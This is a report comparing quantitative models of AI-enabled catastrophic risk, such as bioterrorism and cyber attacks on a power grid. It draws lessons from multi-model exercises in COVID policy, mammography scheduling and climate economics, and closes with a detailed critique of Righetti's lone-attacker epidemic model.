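# Comparing and reconciling AI catastrophic-risk models under common interventions

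## What an AI risk model is and why several need comparing

An AI risk model is an explicit structure that turns assumptions about causes into an estimate of how likely an AI-enabled harm is and how much damage it would do. This report concerns catastrophic harms, such as engineered epidemics, attacks on infrastructure, and humans losing control of AI systems. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced AI to model systemic risk with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

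Meanwhile, the published estimates do not match. Two sets from 2025 concern human-caused epidemics. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts the chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths at 0.15% a year. If AI systems can coach people with science degrees through both the laboratory work and the planning, that chance rises to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the chance of any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities. Strictly speaking, only the first set comes from a risk model. The second comes from a survey, which records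 the experts' conclusions but leaves out most of their causal reasoning.

Suppose a policymaker can enforce only one of two safeguards this year: compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, or stronger protection against jailbreaks (inputs that get an AI system to ignore its safety training). A summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the combined effect of both safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if both safeguards were also in place. Righetti's headline figures assume no further safeguards. Subtracting one group's number from the other's would be meaningless because the two estimates involve different attackers, death tolls and AI capabilities. The policymaker therefore still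 can't tell which safeguard to choose.

### From assumptions to a number

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios that trace the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, combined with estimating the likelihood and severity of each scenario. This follows Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

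For deliberate misuse the simplest numerical form is a product. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success, and then add up the results for all the routes an attack could take. An invented example, with attacks on a country's power grid, looks like this:

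- Baseline, without the AI system: 10 attempts × 2% × 500 deaths = 100 expected deaths a year.
- With the AI system: 15 attempts × 4% × 500 deaths = 300 expected deaths a year.
- Added by the AI system: 200 expected deaths a year.

"Expected" means the average over many imagined years. With 15 independent attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success, more than half of those years have no successful attack and no deaths.

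Risk modellers can break down the 4% in several ways. An event chain splits an attack into steps that must all succeed. If the attacker has a 20% chance of getting in by phishing (tricking an employee into giving up a password) and then a 20% chance of reaching the grid's controls, the chance of doing both is 20% of 20%, or 4%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lays out such step-by-step pathways for six risks, from cyber offence to gradual loss of control. An event tree is a branching version of the chain, with a fork for success or failure at each step.

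A fault tree works backward from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The analyst joins the failures with AND gates, where every cause must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives p × q and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Nuclear engineers first used fault and event trees on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

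A Bayesian network is a graph without loops whose nodes are variables and whose arrows carry conditional probabilities. It suits causes that act in several places. For example, an alert workforce might lower both the chance of phishing and the chance that an intruder goes unnoticed. The modeller can also update the whole estimate when new evidence arrives about one node. However, the network can need many inputs, since a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Because loops aren't allowed, it is also awkward to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

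Most of these probabilities have no historical record, so they come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. A facilitator typically asks for ranges as well as best guesses and then combines the answers. Some teams have tried using AI systems in place of experts, which is cheap but circular when the risk being estimated comes from AI systems.

Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty in the parameters through to the result. A computer draws one value for each parameter from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. The spread can be very wide. Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% around his estimate of 1.0% a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines elicitation and simulation in a six-step method.

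### Three sources of disagreement

When two risk models give different numbers, their builders may disagree about the world and so have used different parameters or structural assumptions, or they may simply have asked different questions.

Two teams with identical beliefs can appear to disagree because they are answering different questions. For the invented grid, one team reports 300 expected deaths a year, while another, using the same inputs, reports a 46% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. The apparent effect of AI also depends on the outcome measured. Expected deaths triple, from 100 to 300 a year, while the chance of at least one successful attack rises by a factor of about 2.5, from 18% to 46%.

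Real figures differ in the same way, and by more. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global damage from cybercrime, which includes spending on defence, and the $16.6 billion in losses that complainants reported to the FBI in 2024. A risk model that starts from the first figure will produce a result about thirty times higher than one that starts from the second. Assumptions about the attacker can also differ without anyone noticing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that two AI laboratories may seem to measure the same risk while assuming different adversaries.

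For the most severe outcomes, it also matters whether a model estimates the probability of catastrophe or of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the probability of an existential outcome into two parts. The first is the probability of a catastrophe times the chance that it ends in an existential outcome. The second is the probability of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe, possibly through gradual and permanent disempowerment. Suppose catastrophes have a 10% probability and one in ten is existential, so the existential risk from the first route is 1%. If a safeguard prevents half of all catastrophes, but only survivable ones, that risk stays at 1%. A team estimating catastrophic risk would correctly report that the safeguard halved it, while a team estimating existential risk would correctly report no effect.

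Parameter values are the second source of disagreement. If team B keeps team A's event chain for the grid but puts the chance that an intruder reaches the controls at 40% instead of 20%, expected deaths with the AI system double to 600. Righetti's report includes a small real example, in which six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) put their own values into the same six-parameter structure. Their median for the AI-assisted case was 0.6% a year and 8,000 expected deaths, against Righetti's 1.0% and 14,000. Those results are fairly close, but Righetti notes that experts can reach "vastly different conclusions, even when using similar models", and gives nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents as examples.

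Team C accepts all of team A's numbers but assumes a different structure, in which attackers also have a 30% chance of getting in through unpatched software. Either route is enough to get in (an OR gate), so the chance of entry rises from 20% to 44%, and expected deaths rise to 660. Suppose the government now trains staff well enough to halve the success rate of phishing.

| Risk model | Difference from A | Expected deaths a year | After phishing training |
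|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 300 | 150 |
| B | intruders reach the controls 40% of the time | 600 | 300 |
| C | a second way in, through unpatched software | 660 | 555 |

The total risks in B and C are within a tenth of each other, but training halves the risk in B and cuts it by only about a sixth in C, where attackers still have the software flaw. A and B have very different total risks, yet training reduces both by the same proportion. The number of deaths avoided still differs, which matters if training is expensive. So it makes sense to follow the advice in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and look at the pathways before the final probabilities.

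Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, a structural assumption that is harder to spot than a missing route. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose each of the two steps on the grid has a success rate of either 10% or 30%, with equal odds. If the two rates vary independently, the average chance of a successful attack is 4%, as before. If they are always high together or low together, it is 5%, and expected deaths rise from 300 to 375 even though neither step's average has changed. Modelling these links takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

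### Comparing, reconciling and averaging

Comparing risk models means putting their results on the same question side by side to find where they differ, without trying to resolve the differences. Reconciling them goes further and tries to remove differences that have no good reason behind them or that evidence can settle. Averaging combines several results into one number, which is convenient but dangerous because it can be done without understanding why the models differ.

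With equal weights, the average of A and C is 480 expected deaths a year. That figure is sensible for making decisions while it is uncertain whether the second way in exists, but it describes neither team's view of the grid. It also hides that the existence of the second way in is the one fact worth paying to learn. A security test of the unpatched software could bring the teams' estimates together in a week.

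In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters learned the results of a randomised trial of how access to AI systems affects laboratory work, and saw one another's forecasts. Their estimates of biological risk then converged notably. It is hard to say how much of this convergence is useful reconciliation, because people who see each other's answers may move together whether or not the evidence warrants it.

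### The case for several risk models

Jackson and colleagues argue against waiting for a single good risk model to replace the field's competing ones. They held a workshop with 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, where an "emerging consensus" was that the field should expect to need multiple risk models. They combined what they heard with literature reviews and their own later analysis. They covered catastrophic misuse in the cyber domain and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, together with some forms of loss of control. They also compared two leading proposals, the scenario-based method of Murray, Barrett and colleagues and a Bayesian network approach to setting risk thresholds.

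Different decisions call for differently structured risk models. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear near that threshold, while one who wants to know which safeguard works best needs a model of the causal pathways through which safeguards act. It also matters whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. Workshop participants suspected that many current methods give something like a lower bound on risk, since they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can be good enough for ranking safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe.

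The other reason to compare several models is deep uncertainty. When nobody knows the right structure, a set of risk models with different assumptions (an ensemble) shows how much the results depend on the choice of structure. If the results converge, we should be more confident in them, and if they diverge, the differences point to the assumptions that matter. Jackson and colleagues cite climate science and epidemiology as precedents, and add that risk models may rank interventions in the same order even when their absolute numbers are far apart.

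This is an argument from expert judgement, and nobody at the workshop tested an ensemble. The paper's three lead authors had also each helped to develop one of the two proposals it compares, which may have inclined them towards a conclusion that leaves room for both. The first reason still seems solid. The second holds only to the extent that the risk models are independent, and AI risk models often are not. Righetti drew on the survey by Williams and colleagues for some parameters and is an author of both works, so the similar size of the two sets of estimates is weak evidence that either is right.

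### What exists so far

No study published by October 2026 appears to have run the same interventions through AI catastrophe models from different teams and reported the results together. Jackson and colleagues list methods for combining results across an ensemble among the field's research priorities, including how to communicate disagreement between risk models.

Several works come close to comparing catastrophic-risk models under common interventions. Anterola and colleagues convert different AI companies' danger thresholds into common terms, using expected harm for cyber attacks, but they compare company policies and describe their cyber parameter values as illustrative. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) simulates interventions and uses AI systems to judge the resulting scenarios, but it studies harm from AI-generated media.

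The closest is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built and compared nine risk models of cyber attacks. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised total risk above the baseline. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. But the nine models describe different attack scenarios, and one team built them all with the same method, so comparing them cannot show whether another team would have reached the same result for any scenario. Barrett and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

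## How other fields run many models on the same question

In epidemiology, cancer research and climate economics, independent teams have applied their own models to an agreed question and reported the answers in a common format. Nobody seems to have done this for AI catastrophes. The organisers of the three exercises described here fixed very different things in advance, which affects how much readers can rely on the results.

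### Reopening a US county in 2020

In spring 2020, US officials had to decide when to let non-essential workplaces reopen, while COVID-19 models often produced conflicting recommendations. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) describes how 16 research groups ran 17 models on one version of that decision. The exercise followed a method Shea and others had set out in *Science* in 2020.

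The organisers described a generic county of about 100,000 people that had stayed at home until 15 May and had recorded 180 cases and six deaths. They supplied daily data on cases, deaths, testing and mobility. Every team had to assume that schools stayed closed, that travel restrictions continued and that nobody traced contacts. The teams then compared four strategies:

- keep non-essential workplaces closed until 15 November
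- reopen them when new daily cases fall to 5% of their peak
- reopen them two weeks after the peak
- reopen them immediately, on 15 May.

For each strategy, the teams estimated five outcomes: infections, deaths, the peak number of people in hospital, the chance of a new outbreak, and the number of days workplaces were closed.

The teams could choose almost everything else. Ten of the models were compartmental, meaning they divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate the flows between them. Five simulated individual people, and one was a neural network. Teams set their own parameter values, chose how to represent uncertainty, and could add extra data. To make the models comparable, the organisers asked for every answer as a probability distribution, described by 100 cut-off points. Each team also filled in a checklist of its assumptions.

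First results were due on 15 June. The teams discussed them on 24 June and submitted second results by 12 July. The median team spent about 64 working hours on the whole exercise, although one spent 1,000.

The organisers averaged the second-round distributions, giving each group equal weight. The median number of infections was 48,100 with immediate reopening and 8,527 with staying closed. Compared with immediate reopening, the 5% rule cut infections by 66% and the two-week rule by 46%. The strategies ranked in the same order for deaths, hospital peaks and the chance of an outbreak, and in the reverse order for days closed. The organisers had hoped that the 5% rule would protect health nearly as well as full closure while letting people back to work sooner, but the combined results did not show this.

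Most individual models ranked the strategies the same way, even though their numbers were far apart. For example, every model projected the most infections under immediate reopening, but the projected number varied widely between models. Shea and colleagues searched the checklists for a structural choice or assumption that predicted high or low projections and found nothing obvious.

They call the consistent ranking unexpected, given how little anyone knew about the virus. It seems less surprising because the four strategies differ only in how long workplaces stay shut. In almost any model where contact between people spreads disease, a longer closure means fewer infections. The agreement therefore gives little reason to expect the same models to agree on a choice between different kinds of policy, such as closing workplaces or requiring masks.

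The organisers also compared the projections with reported deaths in 84 counties of similar size that had kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until November. The median county reported 48 deaths, against a projected median of 73, and the middle half of counties (27 to 71 deaths) fell well inside the middle half of the projection (12 to 228). This is reassuring about the size of the projections, but it tests only one of the four strategies, so it cannot confirm their ranking.

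### Why the teams met between two rounds

The teams had to say how many days workplaces would be closed if they stayed closed from 15 May to 15 November. The answer is 184 and takes no epidemiology to work out, but the teams' first answers varied widely. Some counted from the start of the forecast, others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of a state of emergency, and one team adjusted for essential businesses and for how well people complied. In the second round, every team gave the same answer.

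The discussion exposed other problems with the question. The second strategy was originally to reopen when cases fell to 1% of their peak. In several models cases never fell that far, so the strategy was effectively the same as staying closed. The organisers changed the trigger to 5%. They also gave everyone the same definition of "peak", based on a seven-day average of reported cases, so that an official could apply the rule with the data available on the day.

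Shea and colleagues call this kind of confusion linguistic uncertainty. They wanted to remove it while keeping scientific uncertainty, meaning real disagreement about how the virus spreads or how well an intervention works. Several features of the procedure helped with this:

- The teams produced their first results separately, so each had its own answer before it saw anyone else's.
- The organisers labelled the results with letters, and each team knew only its own letter, so nobody could defer to a famous group.
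- An independent facilitator ran the discussion, which covered the meaning of the terms, useful data and possible reasons for differences. Nobody had to agree on an answer.
- The teams then went away and ran their models again separately.

The results fit this account. The answers on days closed converged on a single number for the strategies where only one number could be right, while the projections of infections still differed widely.

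If the teams had negotiated one best estimate for each strategy early on, an administrator might have missed a threefold difference in the risk of running out of hospital beds. The median hospital peak was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak in cases. But in a county with 200 hospital beds, the chance of running out was 11% if workplaces stayed closed and 34% if they reopened. Single models also tended to be overconfident, typically with less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result.

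The invented power grid from the previous section shows how the same thing could happen with AI risk. Suppose teams A and C meet before running their models, and C drops its second attack route, unpatched software, out of respect for A's reputation. Both teams then report 300 expected deaths a year and find that phishing training halves the risk. A policymaker would reasonably take this as confirmation, and nobody would test the software. But if C's higher figure had come from misreading "attempts per year" as attempts per attacker, C would be right to change it. Discussion helps the teams find out whether they have a real disagreement or one of them has made a mistake, provided that C is free to keep its second route afterwards.

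The exercise doesn't show how well this works in general. It had no comparison group of teams that skipped the discussion, so we can't tell how much of the change between rounds came from clearer definitions and how much from shared data, second thoughts or the influence of other teams' answers.

### Six models of breast cancer screening

The Cancer Intervention and Surveillance Modeling Network (CISNET), which the US National Cancer Institute funds, asked at what ages women should have mammograms and how often. Randomised trials had shown that screening women aged 50 to 74 reduces deaths, but results for women in their forties and older women were inconclusive, and trialling every possible schedule wasn't feasible. *Effects of Mammography Screening Under Different Screening Schedules* (Mandelblatt, Cronin and colleagues, 2009) used six independently developed models to compare schedules.

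The six teams compared 20 screening schedules, which combined ten age ranges with screening every year or every two years. The organisers fixed much more than in the outbreak exercise. All six teams modelled the same group of women, born in 1960, from the age of 25 until death. They shared data on how often breast cancer occurs, how accurate mammograms are, how well treatment works and how often women die of other causes. They also assumed that every woman attends every screening and receives the recommended treatment.

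Each team kept its own assumptions about the disease. Three models tracked the size and growth of tumours, while others moved patients through stages of cancer. Two left out ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and two of the four that included it assumed that some cases never become dangerous. In some models treatment lowered the death rate, and in others it cured a fraction of patients. The teams also used the shared data in different ways. For the accuracy of mammograms, two teams used the observed values directly, one calibrated its model to them, and three used them as a guide when fitting their own values.

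The teams ranked schedules by efficiency. A schedule was inefficient if it needed more mammograms than another but prevented fewer deaths. Eight schedules were efficient in all six models, and seven of those eight involved screening every two years. This agreement is more informative than the agreement about reopening a county, because the ranking also counts mammograms against a schedule, so more screening doesn't automatically raise its rank.

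The size of the benefit was less certain. On average, screening every two years kept 81% of the reduction in deaths that yearly screening achieved, but the figure ranged from 67% to 99% across models and schedules. It was at most 73% in the University of Wisconsin and Harvard model and at least 84% in the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center model. Mandelblatt and colleagues attribute the high figures to a structural assumption in the M.D. Anderson model that screening cures some small tumours that would not have been fatal anyway, so finding them a year earlier saves few lives.

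The consistent ranking also had limits. Suppose a country already screens women every year from 50 to 69 and can afford to add ten years, either from 40 to 49 or from 70 to 79. The table gives the life-years gained per 1,000 women screened, as Mandelblatt and colleagues reported them.

| Model | Start at 40 instead of 50 | Stop at 79 instead of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana-Farber | 25 | 28 |
| Erasmus | 58 | 18 |
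| Georgetown | 34 | 27 |
| M.D. Anderson | 11 | 21 |
| Stanford | 32 | 38 |
| Wisconsin and Harvard | 57 | 19 |

When benefits are counted in life-years, three models favour starting earlier and three favour stopping later. When they are counted in deaths averted, stopping later does better, with a median across models of two extra deaths averted per 1,000 women, compared with one from starting earlier. Life-years give more weight to younger women's deaths because younger women have more years of life to gain. A policymaker making this choice would need to know about these differences as well as the six models' agreement on the ranking.

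Mandelblatt and colleagues found that their conclusions held under less accurate mammograms, newer drugs and the treatment that patients actually receive. They warn that the ranking could change if attendance varies with age. All six models assumed perfect attendance, so comparing them could not reveal this problem. Their estimates of overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms, depended so heavily on assumptions about early disease that the team judged the absolute figures unreliable.

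CISNET has kept its models in use. Mandelblatt, Stout and Schechter (2016), in *Collaborative Modeling of the Benefits and Harms*, re-examined US screening strategies, this time with digital mammography and with results for women of differing breast density, risk and general health. *Reflecting on 20 years of breast cancer modeling in CISNET* describes a related analysis that used three of the models to compare the number of false alarms per death prevented. AI risk modelling has no comparable set of long-lived models that teams can reuse when a new question comes up.

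### Six models of climate and the economy

Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which link population and economic growth to emissions, warming and sometimes the damage that warming causes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compared six of them. The simplest, DICE, treats the world as one economy and has 25 dynamic equations. The most complex, IGSM, joins a detailed economic model with 16 regions to a full simulation of the Earth's climate.

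This study examined how uncertain the future is with very limited climate policy, and how much of that uncertainty comes from the parameters rather than from the choice of model. It did not rank policies. The organisers gave every model the same uncertainty about three parameters: population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles).

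The larger models were too slow to run thousands of times, so the organisers used a shortcut:

1. Each team started from its own central values and moved each parameter up and down in set steps. Five values for each of three parameters gave 125 runs.
2. The organisers fitted a simple quadratic equation to each model's results. For warming by 2100, the equations reproduced more than 99.5% of the variance.
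3. They took probability distributions for the three parameters from outside the models. The one for productivity came from a survey that 13 experts on economic growth completed.
4. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation on every equation, with a million draws from those distributions.

The models represent technology so differently that they had no productivity parameter in common, so each team adjusted its own technology settings until output per person grew faster or slower by the required amount. Climate sensitivity was harder to align because changing it meant changing other settings too. The teams did this in different ways, so some of the remaining differences between models come from the adjustment itself.

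The median warming by 2100 ranged only from 3.6°C to 4.2°C across the six models. The standard deviation of the models' average results was 0.26°C, compared with 0.95°C when parameter uncertainty was included. Looking only at the differences between models would therefore have understated the uncertainty almost fourfold. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that the spread across models is a poor measure of total uncertainty.

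Their result for the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, was very different. The spread of the models' averages was 80% as large as the total spread. Only three of the models calculate damages, and the median cost was about $2 a tonne in one and $15 and $18 in the others, largely because the first assumes much less damage from warming. Structural assumptions therefore mattered most for the social cost of carbon, which is used directly in policy.

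In the outbreak exercise, by contrast, Shea and colleagues found that variation between models was similar to or greater than the variation within any single one. This is probably because their teams picked their own parameter values, so the differences between models included disagreements about parameters. Gillingham and colleagues had removed most of those disagreements by giving every team the same distributions. We can't infer from either result how variation between AI risk models will compare with variation within them, which will depend partly on what the organisers decide to hold constant.

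When the climate study's organisers tested their shortcut against a full simulation of one model, the spread of most outputs was off by about 1%, but the spread of economic damages was off by 44%. The larger error matters for anyone who wants to copy the study, because extreme outcomes drive damages and are the whole subject of catastrophic-risk modelling.

At their central settings, the models gave "remarkably similar" projections. Gillingham and colleagues think this is probably because the models had been through earlier comparisons, after which their builders may have revised them to give similar baselines. The projections still diverged when population, productivity and climate sensitivity were all high. So teams that meet repeatedly can converge over the years even if no single meeting forces them to, and running their models far from the usual settings is one way to find where they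 still differ.

### What carries over to AI risk

The procedure itself should work well for AI risk, since it doesn't require past catastrophes. AI risk modellers could answer separately, discuss what the question means and then answer again, and a median of 64 hours per team is a manageable amount of work. They would probably find the same sort of confusion. For example, "compulsory screening of DNA orders" might cover every supplier in the world or only those in one country, and two teams could easily assume different things without saying so.

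The organisers might also borrow the idea of collecting each team's results instead of its model. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were willing to share the general findings of AI risk models widely, but wanted to keep detailed attack scenarios and parameters within trusted technical bodies. A team with a sensitive model of a biological attack could run it on agreed inputs and share only the outputs, though even these might need protection.

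The harder problem is a lack of evidence. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. The baseline, what attackers could do without AI, is also becoming harder to observe as they make AI a routine part of their work.

The other fields have limited outcome data. The county data covered one strategy out of four, no trial has compared all 20 mammography schedules, and projections for 2100 can't be checked yet. But these fields do have evidence about the parts of their models. The CISNET models had reproduced past trends in breast cancer deaths before anyone used them to compare schedules, and epidemiologists had studied how respiratory infections spread long before 2020. AI risk modellers have some similar evidence, such as trials of how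 much AI systems help novices with particular tasks, but it covers only a few steps in a few scenarios. When several cancer models agree, each has at least passed some test, whereas several AI risk models might agree because their builders consulted the same experts or made the same guess.

AI risk modelling also has fewer independent teams. CISNET had six groups with established models, whereas one group built all nine of the AI risk models of cyber attacks described earlier. AI groups also use different structures, such as event trees and Bayesian networks, and Jackson and colleagues expect comparing their outputs to be a challenge in its own right. The outbreak exercise offers a partial solution, because its common format for answers let a neural network's results be compared with those from a simulation of individual people. However, its organisers found that a common format doesn't explain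 why the answers differ.

The choice of safeguards makes agreement even harder. The four reopening strategies differed in degree, whereas DNA screening and protection against jailbreaks act at different points in an attack. Their ranking depends on where each AI risk model places the attacker's main obstacle, and the teams disagree about that.

Unlike tumours, attackers can also change their plans in response to a safeguard. Most AI risk models assume one fixed line of attack against a fixed defence. If every model in a comparison shares that assumption, as all six cancer models shared the assumption of perfect attendance, they may all overrate a safeguard that attackers can go around. For these reasons, a shared ranking of AI safeguards would deserve less trust than CISNET's. A comparison could still show where the teams disagree, which doesn't require outcome data.

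### An IPCC for AI risk

Someone has to choose the question for a model comparison, invite the teams and write up the findings. Participants in the workshop saw the appeal of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews independently developed models and gives governments a single account of their results.

They were also aware of its weaknesses. IPCC reports depend on consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates of risk can press for them. According to Jackson and colleagues, past reports understated how fast the climate was changing, compared with the upper range of the models' projections. Gillingham and colleagues object that the IPCC has mostly used differences between models as its measure of uncertainty. A similar body for AI could easily do the same, especially while only a handful of AI risk models exist.

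The political pressure on an AI body would probably be at least as strong. AI companies have commercial reasons to present their systems as safe, and governments that see AI as a strategic race may want to do the same. The companies also hold much of the evidence that risk modellers need, such as records of how people misuse AI systems, so a body that excludes them may have little evidence to use. Broad participation makes a body more legitimate, but it also slows agreement and gives interested parties more opportunities to apply pressure. A small group of specialists could work faster but might struggle to win trust or obtain data.

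Workshop participants discussed some partial remedies. Several wanted AI companies to produce at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators to be free to challenge or extend them using independent information. At least one participant warned that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and later audit it. For incident data, participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to report problems directly to their regulator. An equivalent for AI, independent of both government and industry, could collect reports that companies would rather not give to the authorities. Participants also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before a fix exists.

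How the body publishes its findings may matter as much as who sits on it. Shea and colleagues printed the results of all 17 models next to the combined estimate. If an AI body did the same, and committed to it before any results came in, governments and companies could still argue over the wording of the summary, but they would find it much harder to suppress a model whose results they disliked.

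## Published models of AI misuse

A body of this kind would have few risk models to review. Four of those on deliberate misuse of AI systems show the main approaches. Two estimate the risk of human-caused epidemics, and two concern cyber attacks. They differ most in how much of their reasoning is visible. A policymaker can use a model to test a safeguard only if the model sets out the step that the safeguard would affect.

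### Lone attackers and epidemics

GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, published Righetti's report on epidemics caused by lone attackers. He counts a group of up to five people as a lone attacker if no state or terrorist organisation directs them. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

His estimate multiplies six parameters:

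- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try
- laboratory success, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- operational success, the share of those who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as suppliers' checks and the police
- radicalisation, the share who try in a given year
- escalation, the chance that a release turns into an epidemic
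- damage, the number of deaths if it does.

The first four differ between people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table gives his central values. Where it gives two, the second applies if AI systems can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
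|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The last row multiplies the rows above it by a 20% chance of escalation. Its entries add up to 0.16% a year without the AI capabilities and 1.14% with them, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% Righetti got from his simulations. Without AI, about three-quarters of the risk comes from biology PhDs, even though STEM graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, about 60% comes from STEM graduates.

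The report's summary tables label operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculations use it as a success rate. The value for people without doctorates is 26% in some tables and 33% in another, and 50% appears in the text.

The AI scenario depends on two imagined test results. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI systems enable an extra 10% of STEM graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. In the second, a panel of judges gives AI-assisted attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

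The trial would directly determine only one change in the table, the rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. On its own, that change would raise the annual risk from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups in the laboratory, and that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try because they would have a better chance of succeeding. If they were no more likely to try than before, the annual risk would be about 0.69% instead of 1.14%, so nearly half of the increase depends on an assumption about motivation that cannot be checked by testing an AI system.

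The second test result is half of the scenario, but it changes nothing in the table. Righetti expects AI to help people plan, but he also expects those who succeed in the laboratory with AI's help to be less capable, on average, than those who succeed without it. He assumes the two effects on operational success roughly cancel out. This is a reasonable simplification, but it means his model can't show what would happen if AI companies blocked only help with planning.

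The evidence behind the parameters varies widely. The numbers of people come from statistics on degrees and wealth, and the damage estimates come from records of natural epidemics. Righetti estimated the chance of laboratory success by combining estimates of how long attackers would persist with estimates of how often they would succeed after that time. He assumed that only 8% of those who put in a month of work would continue for a year. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most attackers would give up early, so his overall estimate is only about 1%.

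Righetti estimates the chance of operational success from other crimes that need planning. His lower bound comes from plots to kill a US president since the Second World War, two of 32 of which injured their target. For the upper bound he uses a set of sophisticated heists, 18 of 23 of which succeeded. Radicalisation is even harder to estimate. Survey answers for STEM graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year, and he gave them less weight than comparisons with known terrorist plots and assassination attempts. The escalation figure relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds some of the reasoning for security reasons, so most readers cannot verify it.

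### Which numbers are Righetti's

The table shows the eleven reviewers' medians next to Righetti's results, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, annual chance | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers, annual chance | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Righetti, expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
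| Reviewers, expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, and their instructions suggested spending about five hours on the task. Their agreement with him is therefore more useful as a check for obvious mistakes than as an independent opinion.

GovAI's web summary of Righetti's report attributes different figures to him. It gives a rise in annual probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damages. Those probabilities match the reviewers' medians. In the full report, Righetti's own estimate of the increase is larger, and he equates it with 12,000 additional deaths or about $100 billion. Quoting the web summary's figures as his would understate his estimate of the AI-assisted risk by 40%.

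Righetti's figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median of his simulation results. Multiplying the 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths, his central value for damage, gives 3,750, almost twice as many. His range for damage runs from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and the deadliest epidemics raise the average a lot but hardly affect the median. If another team reported the average, its result would look much higher even if it agreed with Righetti about everything.

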